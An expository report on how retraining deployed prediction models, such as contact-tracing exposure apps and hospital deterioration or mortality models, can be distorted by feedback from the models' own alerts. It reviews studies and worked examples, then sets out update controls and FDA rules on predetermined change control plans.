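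Dividing each recorded rate by the share of people tested gives the true infection rate only if infected and uninfected people are equally likely to take a test. In that case, 3.2% / 0.8 and 1.2% / 0.3 both give 4%. But symptoms make equal testing unlikely. Suppose that among contacts without an alert, 30% of the infected take a test but only 5% of the uninfected do. Then 6% of the group takes a test, and the division gives 1.2% / 0.06, or 20%, five times the true rate. To correct the recorded rate, the agency would need to know what share of infected people take a test, and it can't learn that from the people who took one.

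The testing gap can be large. Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2021), in *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing*, surveyed 2,403 Swiss residents from December 2020 to March 2021. Of the 29 SwissCovid app users who received an alert, 20 (69%) took a test and six were positive. Among the 1,152 users without an alert, 8% of those who took a test were positive. The confidence interval around that 8% implies that roughly 250 of the users without an alert, a little over a fifth, took a test.

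If untested users count as uninfected, alerted users were about 12 times as likely to be infected as the others. This ratio is probably too high, because infected people without an alert had less reason to test. Among tested users only, the ratio was nearly four, which is probably too low, because people who test without an alert often have symptoms and are therefore more likely to test positive. Six positive tests are too few to show where the true ratio lies between these two. The difference in testing between alerted users and the others is much clearer. It is consistent with the Zurich study by Ballouz and colleagues, in which 12 of the 18 contacts whose app alert arrived before a tracer's call took a test.

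An agency that retrained on data like the NHS app's, which covered only alerted contacts, could find reason to raise its notification threshold if contacts just above it were rarely infected. It would have no direct evidence for lowering the threshold, because the data would not include infections below it. Each increase would also remove another group of contacts from future data. Proactive contact tracing avoided this problem during its repeated retraining only because its simulator recorded every infection, tested or not.

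Unequal testing doesn't always damage a model's ranking. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, proved that the ranking within a group is preserved if testing depends on true risk, so that the unrecorded infections are those of the infected people at lowest risk. In their simulations of two groups with different average risks, the gap in AUC between the groups stayed at 0.01 or less when the lower-risk group went untested more often. When the higher-risk group went untested more often, the gap widened as more infections went unrecorded.

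When an app directs tests according to predicted risk, retraining on the results tends to preserve a ranking that is already good. But if the model rates a group's risk too low, the group gets too few tests, so the infections that would reveal the error are less likely to be detected.

Unequal testing can begin before a model is introduced. Chang and colleagues compared about 418,000 admissions of Black and White patients in a Boston hospital's records. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood cultures, which some definitions of sepsis rely on. The researchers caution that this does not prove doctors tested Black patients too little for their level of risk. But a sepsis model trained on such records could underestimate Black patients' risk, and doctors who followed it would test them even less.

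### Wrong alerts that come true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a very ill patient who a model wrongly predicts will die. If doctors trust the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die as a result. The death makes the prediction look correct in the record, and retraining on that record strengthens the error.

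Good accuracy after deployment can't rule out that a model is causing harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

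In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. When everyone receives the treatment, tumour growth predicts survival with an AUC of 0.60. When the new policy withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of every 100 of them die. This widens the survival gap between the two groups from 20 to 40 percentage points and raises the AUC to 0.70. A retrained model would lower the predicted survival of patients with fast-growing tumours from 50% to 30%, which would look like an even better reason to withhold radiotherapy.

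In numerical experiments with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 and helpful policies that lowered it. Whether a change in AUC indicates benefit or harm depends on how patients were treated before the model was introduced. Suppose the predicted outcome is bad and the treatment is effective. If no one received the treatment before and the model is used to direct it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUC is a good sign, because those patients now do better than their risk suggested. If everyone received it before and the model is used to withdraw it from low-risk patients, a fall in AUC is a bad sign. These rules come from a simplified setting with one binary patient characteristic and a previous policy that treated everyone alike.

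The same researchers proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has had no effect on the outcome it predicts, and concluded that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion doesn't apply to exposure notification, where a perfectly calibrated model can still prevent many infections among other people.

An infection model's predictions could become self-fulfilling only if the response to them exposed people to the disease, for example if a hospital moved flagged patients onto a ward with confirmed cases.

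### Correct alerts that look wrong

Retraining can also make a model underestimate risks that its own alerts helped to reduce. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, imagine a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. A model identifies the risk, so doctors take patients off the drug. If developers then retrain the model on the prescriptions patients had when it scored them and the admissions that followed, it will underestimate the drug's risk, because many of those patients stopped taking the drug after they were scored.

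Hospital data can contain this effect before anyone installs a machine-learning model, because staff already respond to warning signs. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to compare two predictors of death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, which can signal a treatable haemorrhage, predicted death no better than chance, while age, which is untreatable, was a far stronger predictor. A model trained on these records would direct doctors towards the oldest patients and away from those who are bleeding. The comparison shows that retrospective accuracy is a poor guide to which warnings deserve a response. It doesn't prove that treatment hid the link between low haemoglobin and death, since haemoglobin might predict death within a day poorly for other reasons.

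Adding treatment as a model input may not help, and Ansari and colleagues explain how it can make predictions worse. Doctors treat the patients who look most ill, so treatment is often associated with bad outcomes in the data. The model then assigns treated patients a higher risk, which moves its predictions further from the outcomes that treatment has improved.

Some infection models face this problem. Ansari and colleagues mention a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive medication. If developers retrained it on records from after its launch, it would predict a lower risk for the kind of people who had benefited from the medication.

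Exposure alerts can have a similar effect on the background risk. When people in a town quarantine, fewer people there catch the virus, and a refitted model correctly assigns everyone a lower background risk. It would be a mistake to read this lower figure as the risk without the app. Liley and colleagues make the same point about influenza. The risk of flu looks low after widespread vaccination, which could naively suggest that people no longer need the vaccine.

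A drop in measured accuracy is weak evidence that alerts are preventing harm. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury changed what doctors did, but patients did no better. In the first trial, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with the alerts and 8.6% without them.

### False positives that grow with each update

Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when a hospital keeps retraining a model on outcomes that its wrong alerts have caused. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, each at least 48 hours long, to predict death, which occurred in about 10% of stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the patient's label changed from survival to death. Missed deaths did not change the labels, because the researchers assumed that patients who die despite treatment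 would have died anyway.

After each update, the researchers reset the alert threshold to keep the false positive rate at 20% in the data available to the hospital. They then measured the actual false positive rate on patients whose labels the model had not affected. With logistic regression, this actual rate kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC stayed almost the same.

A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive. The first model wrongly flags 180 of the 900, or 20%. If doctors trust every flag, the hospital records 280 deaths and 720 survivors. The developers reset the threshold so that the model flags 20% of recorded survivors, which adds 144 people. The model now flags 324 of the 900 patients who would have survived, or 36%. Another round brings the rate to 49%. The model still ranks the patients in the same order of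 risk, so the AUC hasn't changed, and an agency that compared model versions by AUC would miss the problem.

Feedback can also worsen a model's ranking of patients. Adam and colleagues compared random forests in a version that followed the hospital year by year from 1998 to 2019. Without feedback, a model updated every year had a much higher AUC than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. With feedback, the old model did better than the updated one. A hospital can therefore lose accuracy either by leaving a model alone or by updating it, and may not be able to tell from its records which loss is larger.

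The method of updating made a considerable difference:

| Update method | Data used | Rise in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One small adjustment | Newest batch only | Fastest |
| Full refit | Past year only | Among the fastest |
| One small adjustment | All new data, without the original training data | Fast at first, then close to a full refit on all data |
| One small adjustment | All data, including the original training data | Among the slowest |
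| Full refit | All data, including the original training data | Among the slowest |

The method in the first row is the simplest form of online updating. It takes little computation, and a hospital can discard each batch of patient records after using it. But no older records with correct labels remain to offset the new errors. Earlier researchers had recommended refitting on the past year's data for this hospital because that method adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records software in 2008. Fast adaptation does harm, however, when the model itself has changed the labels.

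The doctors' trust in the model determined how many of its wrong predictions became wrong labels. When doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly than when they always followed it. The doctors' own false positive rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%, mattered much less than the model's.

In a more realistic version, doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate increased. This slowed the increase for a gradient-boosting model but not for the random forest. The simulated doctors judged each model by its error rate on the original training data. The random forest's error rate on that data fell because its threshold had risen, so the doctors trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients.

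Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and its central assumption, that every patient whom a doctor wrongly expects to die then dies, is extreme. An exposure app would not show the same runaway growth, because a false alarm does not infect anyone. Its feedback comes mainly from missing tests and leads to more missed detections.

### Predictions that settle and predictions that swing

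Liley and colleagues studied the case where treatment works and developers keep replacing the model with one fitted to the latest outcomes. The first model learns the risk without any intervention. Its predictions determine how much treatment patients receive, and the second model learns the risk under that treatment. If h is the function that turns one prediction into the risk observed after doctors have acted on it, then

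next prediction = h(current prediction)

A higher prediction leads to more treatment and so to a lower observed risk, which means that h, the function from prediction to observed risk, slopes downward. Exactly one prediction therefore equals the risk observed after doctors act on it. Liley and colleagues proved that the effect of repeated retraining depends on the steepness of h. If the slope at that prediction is −1 or steeper, the predictions end up alternating between two values, unless they start there. They converge if, roughly, the strength of the doctors' response to the score multiplied by the effect of that response on risk stays below 1 for all predictions.

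Take a patient with a 50% risk of illness without treatment. Suppose doctors give treatment in proportion to the prediction, and full treatment would cut the risk by 80%. Then

next = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × current)

The slope is −0.4, so the predictions converge. In a second hospital, doctors fully treat the same kind of patient, but only if the predicted risk is above 30%. Treatment lowers the risk from 50% to 10%, so each retraining moves the prediction to the other side of the threshold.

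| Model | Graded treatment: predicted risk | Graded treatment: share who fall ill | Threshold of 30%: predicted risk | Threshold of 30%: share who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| First retraining | 30% | 38% | 10% | 50% |
| Second retraining | 38% | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| Third retraining | 35% | 36% | 10% | 50% |
| Later | 36% | 36% | Alternates | Alternates |

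In the first hospital, the prediction settles at about 36%, and 36% of these patients do fall ill, so the model would pass a calibration check. But the risk without treatment is still 50%, and a doctor who mistakes 36% for that risk will treat too little. Patients are also worse off than under the original model, which overestimated the observed risk but kept illness at 30%. Retraining causes 57 more illnesses per 1,000 such patients.

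In the second hospital, every other group of patients goes untreated, and an average of 30% of patients fall ill, compared with 10% if the hospital had kept the original model. A threshold is an extreme case of a steep response. Liley and colleagues proved the theorem for smooth responses, so this example illustrates the oscillation, but the theorem does not directly apply to it.

Better statistics don't solve the problem. In these examples every model fits its data perfectly, and Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which the fitting method improves from one version to the next while performance gets worse. Hospital managers who saw this could reasonably refuse an update even if it was technically an improvement.

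The theorem assumes that the disease and the doctors' habits stay the same, that each round involves new patients, and that developers use only the latest data. Real developers often keep old records, which would make the swings smaller. Doctors also rarely stop a treatment completely because one score has fallen. The more plausible danger is what happened at the first hospital, where the predictions look stable and accurate although their meaning has changed.

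### Data altered by other models

A hospital may run dozens of prediction models, and one can alter the records used to train another. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospital systems in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. To compare models fairly, they set every threshold to catch 90% of cases and measured how much specificity (one minus the false positive rate) fell.

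| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A model that predicts death, retrained once after use | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A new model that predicts death, trained after a kidney-injury model had been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Models for death and kidney injury, both in use | 1% to 28% of each other's effective accuracy |

If a model's specificity falls by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, its false positive rate rises from 20% to 36%. The hospital still catches 90% of cases but has to respond to nearly twice as many false alarms.

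In the second scenario, a model has the same problem even though it has never been used. Kidney injury often precedes death, so doctors who prevent it also prevent some deaths. A mortality model later trained on these patients gives too little weight to the early signs of kidney injury, because some patients who had those signs survived after treatment. The same would happen to a new infection model trained on test results collected while an older app was running, even if the two shared no code.

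The ranges are wide because the loss depends on how far doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works, and a hospital rarely knows either in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every simulated setting, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when a prediction influenced a patient's care. Without that record, nobody can later identify which labels the model could have changed.

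### A smaller effect in a Toronto hospital

The closest thing to a real-world measurement comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts before deciding whether to retrain the model. They surveyed clinicians at the time of the alerts and reviewed patients' charts afterwards. The clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed.

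The researchers then retrained models assuming that an alert prevents deterioration 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They judged 10% to be closest to what they had seen on the wards. The AUC fell by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. A model that started with an AUC of 0.85 and lost 0.01 every year would be at 0.80 after five years.

The loss was small partly because the alerts seldom prevented deterioration. More effective alerts would distort the training data more. If a group of alerted patients has a true risk of 30% and the alerts prevent one in ten deteriorations, the recorded rate will be 27%. If they prevented half, the recorded rate would be 15%, and a retrained model would rank these patients below others who are in much less danger.

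Colacci and colleagues based their estimate on 100 alerts at one hospital. If ten of those alerts prevented deterioration, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18% because of chance alone. Clinicians observed the alerts on real wards, but the study calculated the loss of accuracy from retraining scenarios because the hospital had not yet decided whether to retrain. The only public account appears to be a conference poster. The main result is a change in AUC, which does not show how much the false positive rate or calibration would change. In a logistic-regression simulation by Adam and colleagues, AUC barely changed while false positives multiplied.

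Colacci and colleagues also found that removing suspect records before retraining may reduce the loss. They left out every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, because the alert might have prevented the deterioration. This protects the ranking but worsens calibration. Of 100 alerted patients with a 30% risk, the 70 who did not deteriorate would be removed and the 30 who did would stay. Every alerted patient left in the data would have deteriorated, so the retrained model would greatly overestimate the risk of similar patients. It would then raise more false alarms unless the hospital recalibrated it or moved the threshold.

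Adam and colleagues had tested a more drastic version, which removed every patient the model had flagged, whatever the outcome. It came closest to the ideal of removing only the false labels. Removing a random selection of the excess positive records worked nearly as well, but removing the flagged patients with the least confident predictions worked worse than removing records at random. They warn that the result depends on the data, because removing flagged patients improved the AUC even when there was no feedback.

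*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes the same trade-off in evaluating a model. Using every patient includes outcomes that treatment has changed, while using only untreated patients leaves a group that differs from the rest, since hospitals seldom assign treatment at random. When hospitals treat every patient above a fixed threshold, the usual statistical reweighting can't correct for this difference, because there are no untreated patients above the threshold to stand in for the treated ones. For an exposure app like the NHS one, removing the alerted contacts would leave no data.

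The simulations and the Toronto study differ mainly in how often an alert changes the outcome. In the worst case Adam and colleagues examined, every false alarm a doctor trusted changed a label. In Toronto, clinicians disagreed with a third of the alerts, and perhaps one alert in ten prevented deterioration. The Toronto conditions are more typical of hospital warning systems that leave decisions to staff, so a hospital that retrains such a model once or twice probably risks a modest loss. The simulated results matter more where staff follow alerts almost automatically, treatment is very effective or updates are frequent.

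The Toronto result is less reassuring for exposure apps. In Toronto, about a tenth of the bad outcomes among alerted patients disappeared from the records. In the example of two equally infected groups, a fifth of infections go unrecorded among alerted contacts and 70% among the others, and the Swiss survey suggests that a testing gap of that size is realistic. An agency that retrained an app on reported tests would therefore start with much more distorted data than the hospital did, and it would have no patient charts to search for the missing infections.

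## Controlling updates to a model in use

An agency risks drift if it never updates its model and label feedback if it refits the model to its own records. It can't avoid both risks, but it can decide how much an update may change, which records to use for it, and what tests a new version must pass before it sends alerts. The six steps below are in the order an agency would take them. Most of the evidence again comes from hospital records and simulations.

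### Deciding how much to change

| Choice | What changes | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing | Short use, or very few known outcomes | Drift |
| Recalibration | One or two numbers that shift every prediction | Infection becomes rarer or more common | Wrong weights stay in place |
| Scheduled retraining | All the weights, on set dates | A new variant or vaccine, with many reliable labels | Label feedback |
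| Continuous learning | All the weights, after every batch | Fast change, with quick and complete labels | Errors enter before anyone checks them |

The number of known infections limits the choice of update. On the log-odds scale, the standard error of an intercept correction is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of infections, so 100 infections fix the corrected odds to within about 20% either way (two standard errors). A regional authority that sends 300 alerts a week, of which 3.4% lead to a reported infection, would need ten weeks to collect 100. Retraining needs far more infections because it estimates many weights from them.

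Recalibration is the better first choice while the model still ranks people well, as models usually did in the hospital studies of drift. It leaves the order of contacts unchanged, so it cannot create new ranking errors, and staff can check by hand the one or two numbers it changes. It does not help when the ranking is wrong, as it would be with a variant that spreads further through the air.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested whether retraining helps, using records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would bring several long episodes of very high blood sugar. They split the patients into six groups by date and updated the model as each group arrived. Refitting on all past records gave an average AUC of 0.64 or 0.65, depending on the analysis, against 0.59 to 0.62 for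 a model they never updated. Refitting on the newest group alone gave 0.60 or 0.61, hardly better than not updating. A random sample of all past records, about the size of one group, did nearly as well as the full refit, so the benefit came mainly from covering several periods rather than from more data. Glucose sensors supplied the labels whatever the model predicted, so the study leaves out label feedback and shows retraining under good conditions.

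Continuous learning works poorly for an exposure app because test results arrive up to two weeks after the exposure. If infections double every week, a model fitted to complete outcomes reflects an epidemic a quarter of the current size. An agency can handle fast change without changing the weights by recomputing background risk every day from recent test reports and using it as an input. Kendall (2026), looking back on the NHS app, writes that its data gave an estimate of the epidemic's growth at least five days before other methods did. The data also clearly showed the fall in infectiousness per contact after vaccination, the kind of change that would justify refitting μ.

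### Getting labels that the alerts did not shape

An agency running an exposure app can get unbiased labels by picking contacts at random, whether or not the app alerted them, and offering them all a test in the same way. In the earlier example, two groups of contacts each had a true infection rate of 4%, but unequal testing produced recorded rates of 3.2% and 1.2%. Testing 5,000 random people in each group would find about 200 infections per group, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point on each rate, and the false gap would disappear.

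Some people will decline the test. If 70% of infected contacts and 50% of uninfected ones accept, the infection rate among those tested is 5.5% instead of 4%. The ranking stays correct because the rate is 5.5% in both groups. This requires alerted and unalerted contacts to accept at similar rates, which is hard to arrange when an alert has already worried one group. The invitation also reveals to unalerted contacts that they were exposed. To avoid this, the agency could send the same invitation to some users with no recorded contact, who would also provide the unexposed records that the fitting method needs to estimate background risk.

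Testing every contact at the same rate uses most of the tests on people at very low risk. At an infection rate of 0.5%, it takes an average of 200 tests to find one infection. The agency can instead sample 10% of contacts near the threshold and 1% of the others, then count each result near the threshold 10 times and each other result 100 times. The weighted results represent all contacts, but they are noisier, because one unexpected infection far below the threshold counts as 100. The method also fails for any group with no chance of selection. The strongest objection is that tests are scarce early in an epidemic, and sampling leaves fewer of them for patients with symptoms.

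Random testing is not enough in a hospital, because an alert leads to treatment that can change the outcome. The hospital also needs a hold-out group, a random set of patients whose doctors do not see the alerts. The ethical objection is that withholding the alerts will let some of these patients fall ill unnecessarily, if the alerts are right and the treatment works. Ansari and colleagues warn that this risk is greater once doctors rely on the alerts.

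Hospitals often don't know whether their alerts help, and the two trials of kidney-injury alerts found no benefit to patients. Where the benefit is unproven, patients in the hold-out group are not losing a known advantage, and comparing them with the others is the best way to find out whether there is one. This argument for a hold-out group weakens as evidence of benefit builds up. A hospital can also introduce the model ward by ward, in random order, and use the wards still waiting as the hold-out group. If the hospital could not have launched everywhere at once, nobody loses an alert they would otherwise have had. However, this provides labels unaffected by alerts only until the last ward joins.

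Another argument for a hold-out group is that patients are also harmed without one, because the model gets worse with each retraining. In the earlier example, alerts prevented 20 illnesses per 1,000 patients. If a hospital with 20,000 patients a year held out 5% of them, about 20 more people would fall ill. The alerts would still prevent 380 illnesses among the rest, so the hold-out group would prevent more illnesses than it allowed if it stopped retraining from reducing that benefit by more than about 5%. But those 20 people would be harmed for the benefit of others, and an ethics committee could reasonably require the group's consent. The group would also have only about 48 illnesses a year, which is enough to estimate the untreated rate as 4.8%, give or take 1.3 points, and so to guide a recalibration, but far too few to refit a model with dozens of inputs.

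Withholding exposure alerts to collect labels would be much harder to defend. The NHS app averted about 0.14 cases per alert, so withholding 1% of its 7 million alerts would have led to roughly 10,000 more cases and 100 more deaths, mostly among people who had no say in the decision. It would also have been unnecessary, because random testing provides the same labels without withholding any alerts.

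### Limiting the damage that errors can do

Clean labels will cover only part of the training data, so the agency also has to limit how far the model's errors can spread through the rest. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested several ways of doing this on about 31,000 intensive-care records. They trained models to predict death, using data from 1996 to 1998, and updated them every year until 2019. As in their earlier simulation, each wrong prediction of death changed the patient's label from survival to death.

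Developers often choose the threshold that maximises F1, which on these records had a false positive rate of 0.19. The researchers instead looked for the lowest false positive rate that still left the model clinically acceptable, and used a threshold with a rate of 0.09. After 2002, the models with the lower rate had a higher AUC on average, for both a small neural network and a deeper one.

A simplified example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose a hospital trains on 10,000 stays and then adds 20,000 new ones, with a death rate of 10% throughout. A false positive rate of 19% turns 3,420 of the 18,000 new survivors into recorded deaths, which is more than the 3,000 real deaths in the whole data set. A rate of 9% turns 1,620 survivors into recorded deaths. However, a stricter threshold misses more patients from the first day. In the fuller version of the method, doctors set a minimum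 acceptable performance. Developers then simulate several rounds of updating for each threshold that meets it and keep the one with the best average performance over time.

Correcting labels can work better than raising the threshold. Adam and colleagues compared two models. One had a false positive rate of 20%, but half of its errors were corrected before they became labels. The other had a rate of 10% and no corrections. Both put about the same number of false labels into the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some of the confident ones. However, hospitals can't always correct errors. If a patient dies in palliative care, for example, nobody can observe whether treatment would have saved them. The researchers suggest asking doctors for their opinion before and just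 after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients, and leaving out records where the prediction seems unreliable. On a set of credit records, none of the automatic methods found the false labels better than chance.

Simpler models also declined less when labels were bad. At a false positive rate of 20%, logistic regression started with the highest AUC and lost much less than a network with four hidden layers, which could fit the false labels closely. At 10%, the size of the model made no clear difference. Without feedback, the deep network overtook logistic regression once it had enough data, so a hospital with clean labels would lose accuracy by using a simple model. Dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), two standard ways of restraining a network, also slowed the decline substantially.

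Which records the developers kept for training mattered more than how often they updated the model. In tests on income data, frequent small updates did no worse than rare large ones when the developers kept all the old records, but significantly worse when they kept only a moving window of recent ones.

These are worst-case results, and the advice reverses for exposure apps. Adam and colleagues note that their results also hold with the two types of error swapped, when missed cases are the errors that change labels. The false labels in an app's records come from untested infections, so an agency should limit missed detections. Raising the threshold, as advised for hospitals, would make its training data worse. It should keep the threshold low or test a sample of the contacts below it.

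### Comparing the old and new models person by person

Before release, the agency tests the candidate against the model in use, on the same people. Totals alone can hide a large change. Suppose that each model catches 240 of 300 infected contacts:

| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 210 | 30 |
| Old model misses | 30 | 30 |

Both models have a sensitivity of 80%, but the new one does not warn 30 people whom the old one would have warned. The agency can check whether those 30 people share a characteristic, such as a type of phone or a region, which would suggest a fault that can't be seen from overall sensitivity.

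Testing both models on the same people also detects a decline sooner. If the candidate detected 20 people the current model missed, but missed 40 the current model detected, its sensitivity would be 73%. If the results came from two separate groups of 300, a gap that large would occur by chance about 5 times in 100. A paired test uses only the 60 people on whom the models disagree, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance a little over once in 100 times.

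Backwards trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct decisions that the new model also gets right. Among the infected contacts above, it is 210/240, or 87.5%. Because this figure depends on the thresholds of both models, *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposed a version based on ranking. This version uses pairs made up of one patient with the outcome and one without. It is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. In the paper's small example, an update raised the number of correctly ranked pairs from 26 to 28 out of 30 but reversed one pair that the old model had ranked correctly, so the compatibility was 25/26.

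If the new model's AUC is at least as high as the old one's, the two AUCs set a minimum for this measure:

lowest possible compatibility = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

If the old and updated models both have an AUC of 0.73, as in the NHS data, the minimum compatibility is 63%, so the update could reverse up to 37% of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly. Ötles and colleagues also added a penalty for such reversals to the training error. On intensive-care records, this raised compatibility by a small amount, 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), without a significant loss of AUC.

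The main argument for compatibility is that doctors learn when to trust a model, and an update that fails on cases where they trust it can make doctor and model together perform worse. This matters less for an exposure app, because users see too few alerts to learn when to trust it. For them the problem is unequal treatment, since two passengers in the same carriage can get different messages if their phones run different versions. A compatibility penalty can also preserve the old model's mistakes, because if its errors have changed the labels, some of its wrong decisions will look correct.

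Retraining can change individual decisions even when overall accuracy barely changes. In the diabetes study, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. Bilionis and colleagues also found that models with nearly equal accuracy disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions, so the choice among them was partly arbitrary. Refitting on all past data gave the most consistent predictions, and refitting on the newest group gave some of the least consistent.

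Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. These are small differences in a small study of one disease, but they did not always show up in the AUC, so an agency needs to count unstable predictions by group. The researchers also tried withholding predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable, but predictions were withheld more often for children from lower-income families.

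### Stopping a slow decline

A test that lets each new version be slightly worse than the last can allow a large total loss. If an agency accepts any candidate whose sensitivity is at most one percentage point lower than the current version's, ten updates can reduce sensitivity from 80% to 70% without any of them failing the test. Drug regulators call this bio-creep, because it can also happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, simulated rules for approving model updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules with no limit on the total error. Rules that controlled the rate of bad approvals over the whole series limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

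The simplest protection is to compare every candidate with both the original model and the current one, and to limit the total decline allowed over the model's lifetime, for example to two points. The models must be tested on the same recent data. But drift may have weakened the original so much that it is easy to beat, so the agency also needs a fixed minimum sensitivity. Feng and colleagues assumed a population that does not change, so their guarantees do not apply directly to an epidemic.

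Repeated testing can also let a worse update through by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is unacceptably worse, an agency that tests 20 such updates has a 64% chance of approving at least one. Keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing only 0.25% per test, which requires more than twice as many people in each test.

Even a single test needs a large sample. Suppose the old model and the candidate are equally good and disagree on 20% of infected people, as in the table above. To show with 95% confidence and 80% power that the candidate is less than one point worse, the agency needs about 12,400 infected people with known results. For a margin of five points, it needs about 500. A regional authority that learns of ten infections a week would take almost a year to collect 500, and two updates that each passed at that margin could together lose almost ten points.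 An authority of that size should update rarely or pool its data with others.

### Running silently, logging versions and keeping a way back

A new version first runs silently, scoring real people while alerts still come from the old version. This catches faults that a test on stored data can miss, such as an input that arrives in the wrong format or a sudden jump in the number of alerts. For an exposure app, the silent period should last at least two weeks, so that test results can come in. The outdated model stays in use in the meantime, which can be serious when a new variant is spreading. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial cannot show how the model's errors would change future labels, because nobody acts on the predictions.

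The agency should release the new version to a small random share of phones or wards first, so that it can fairly compare what people do after each version's alerts. This treats similar people differently for a few weeks, and the agency would have to explain that to users of a national app.

Each alert needs a record of the model version, the threshold, the score and, where possible, whether anyone acted on it, so that developers can later find the labels the alert might have changed. In an exposure app, this log conflicts with privacy, because a version number that only 5% of phones carry would make a person's data easier to single out. The agency can reduce this risk by releasing the new version to whole regions in random order, although regional differences then make the comparison between versions less precise.

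To be able to reverse an update, the agency must store the old model and make sure it still works with current inputs, since a change like Google's recalibration of Bluetooth readings could make its threshold wrong. If the weights and threshold are in a settings file that phones download every day, the agency can reverse an update in about a day, while a new app version may take weeks to reach everyone. The agency should also decide beforehand when to reverse an update, for example if the alert rate rises by half while infections stay level. After the reversal, it has to exclude or reweight the labels collected under the faulty version before the next retraining.

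### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A 2022 law created an exception called a predetermined change control plan (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make them without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding.

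A plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, explains that a change qualifies only if the plan names it and the new version meets performance criteria set in advance. If a retrained model doesn't meet those criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and will usually need a new application. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* states that the plan must also specify whether updates are automatic or manual, how often they happen, and whether they are the same at every site.

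Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA requires the new one to be substantially equivalent to the version it reviewed before any changes under that plan. This guards against bio-creep, because manufacturers can't lower the standard over successive products by comparing a new device with a version whose performance has already declined.

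Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which included a way of notifying users. The study did not establish why so few manufacturers apply. Plans are optional, and a company that rarely updates its model gains little from one.

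The guidance allows for continuous learning, since it covers changes that software makes automatically, as the National Law Review notes. But no continuously learning device had reached the US market when FDA official Jessica Paulsen addressed an advisory committee in November 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. A June 2026 Congressional Research Service overview mentions none. In practice, manufacturers update an authorised model in separate versions that they test before release.

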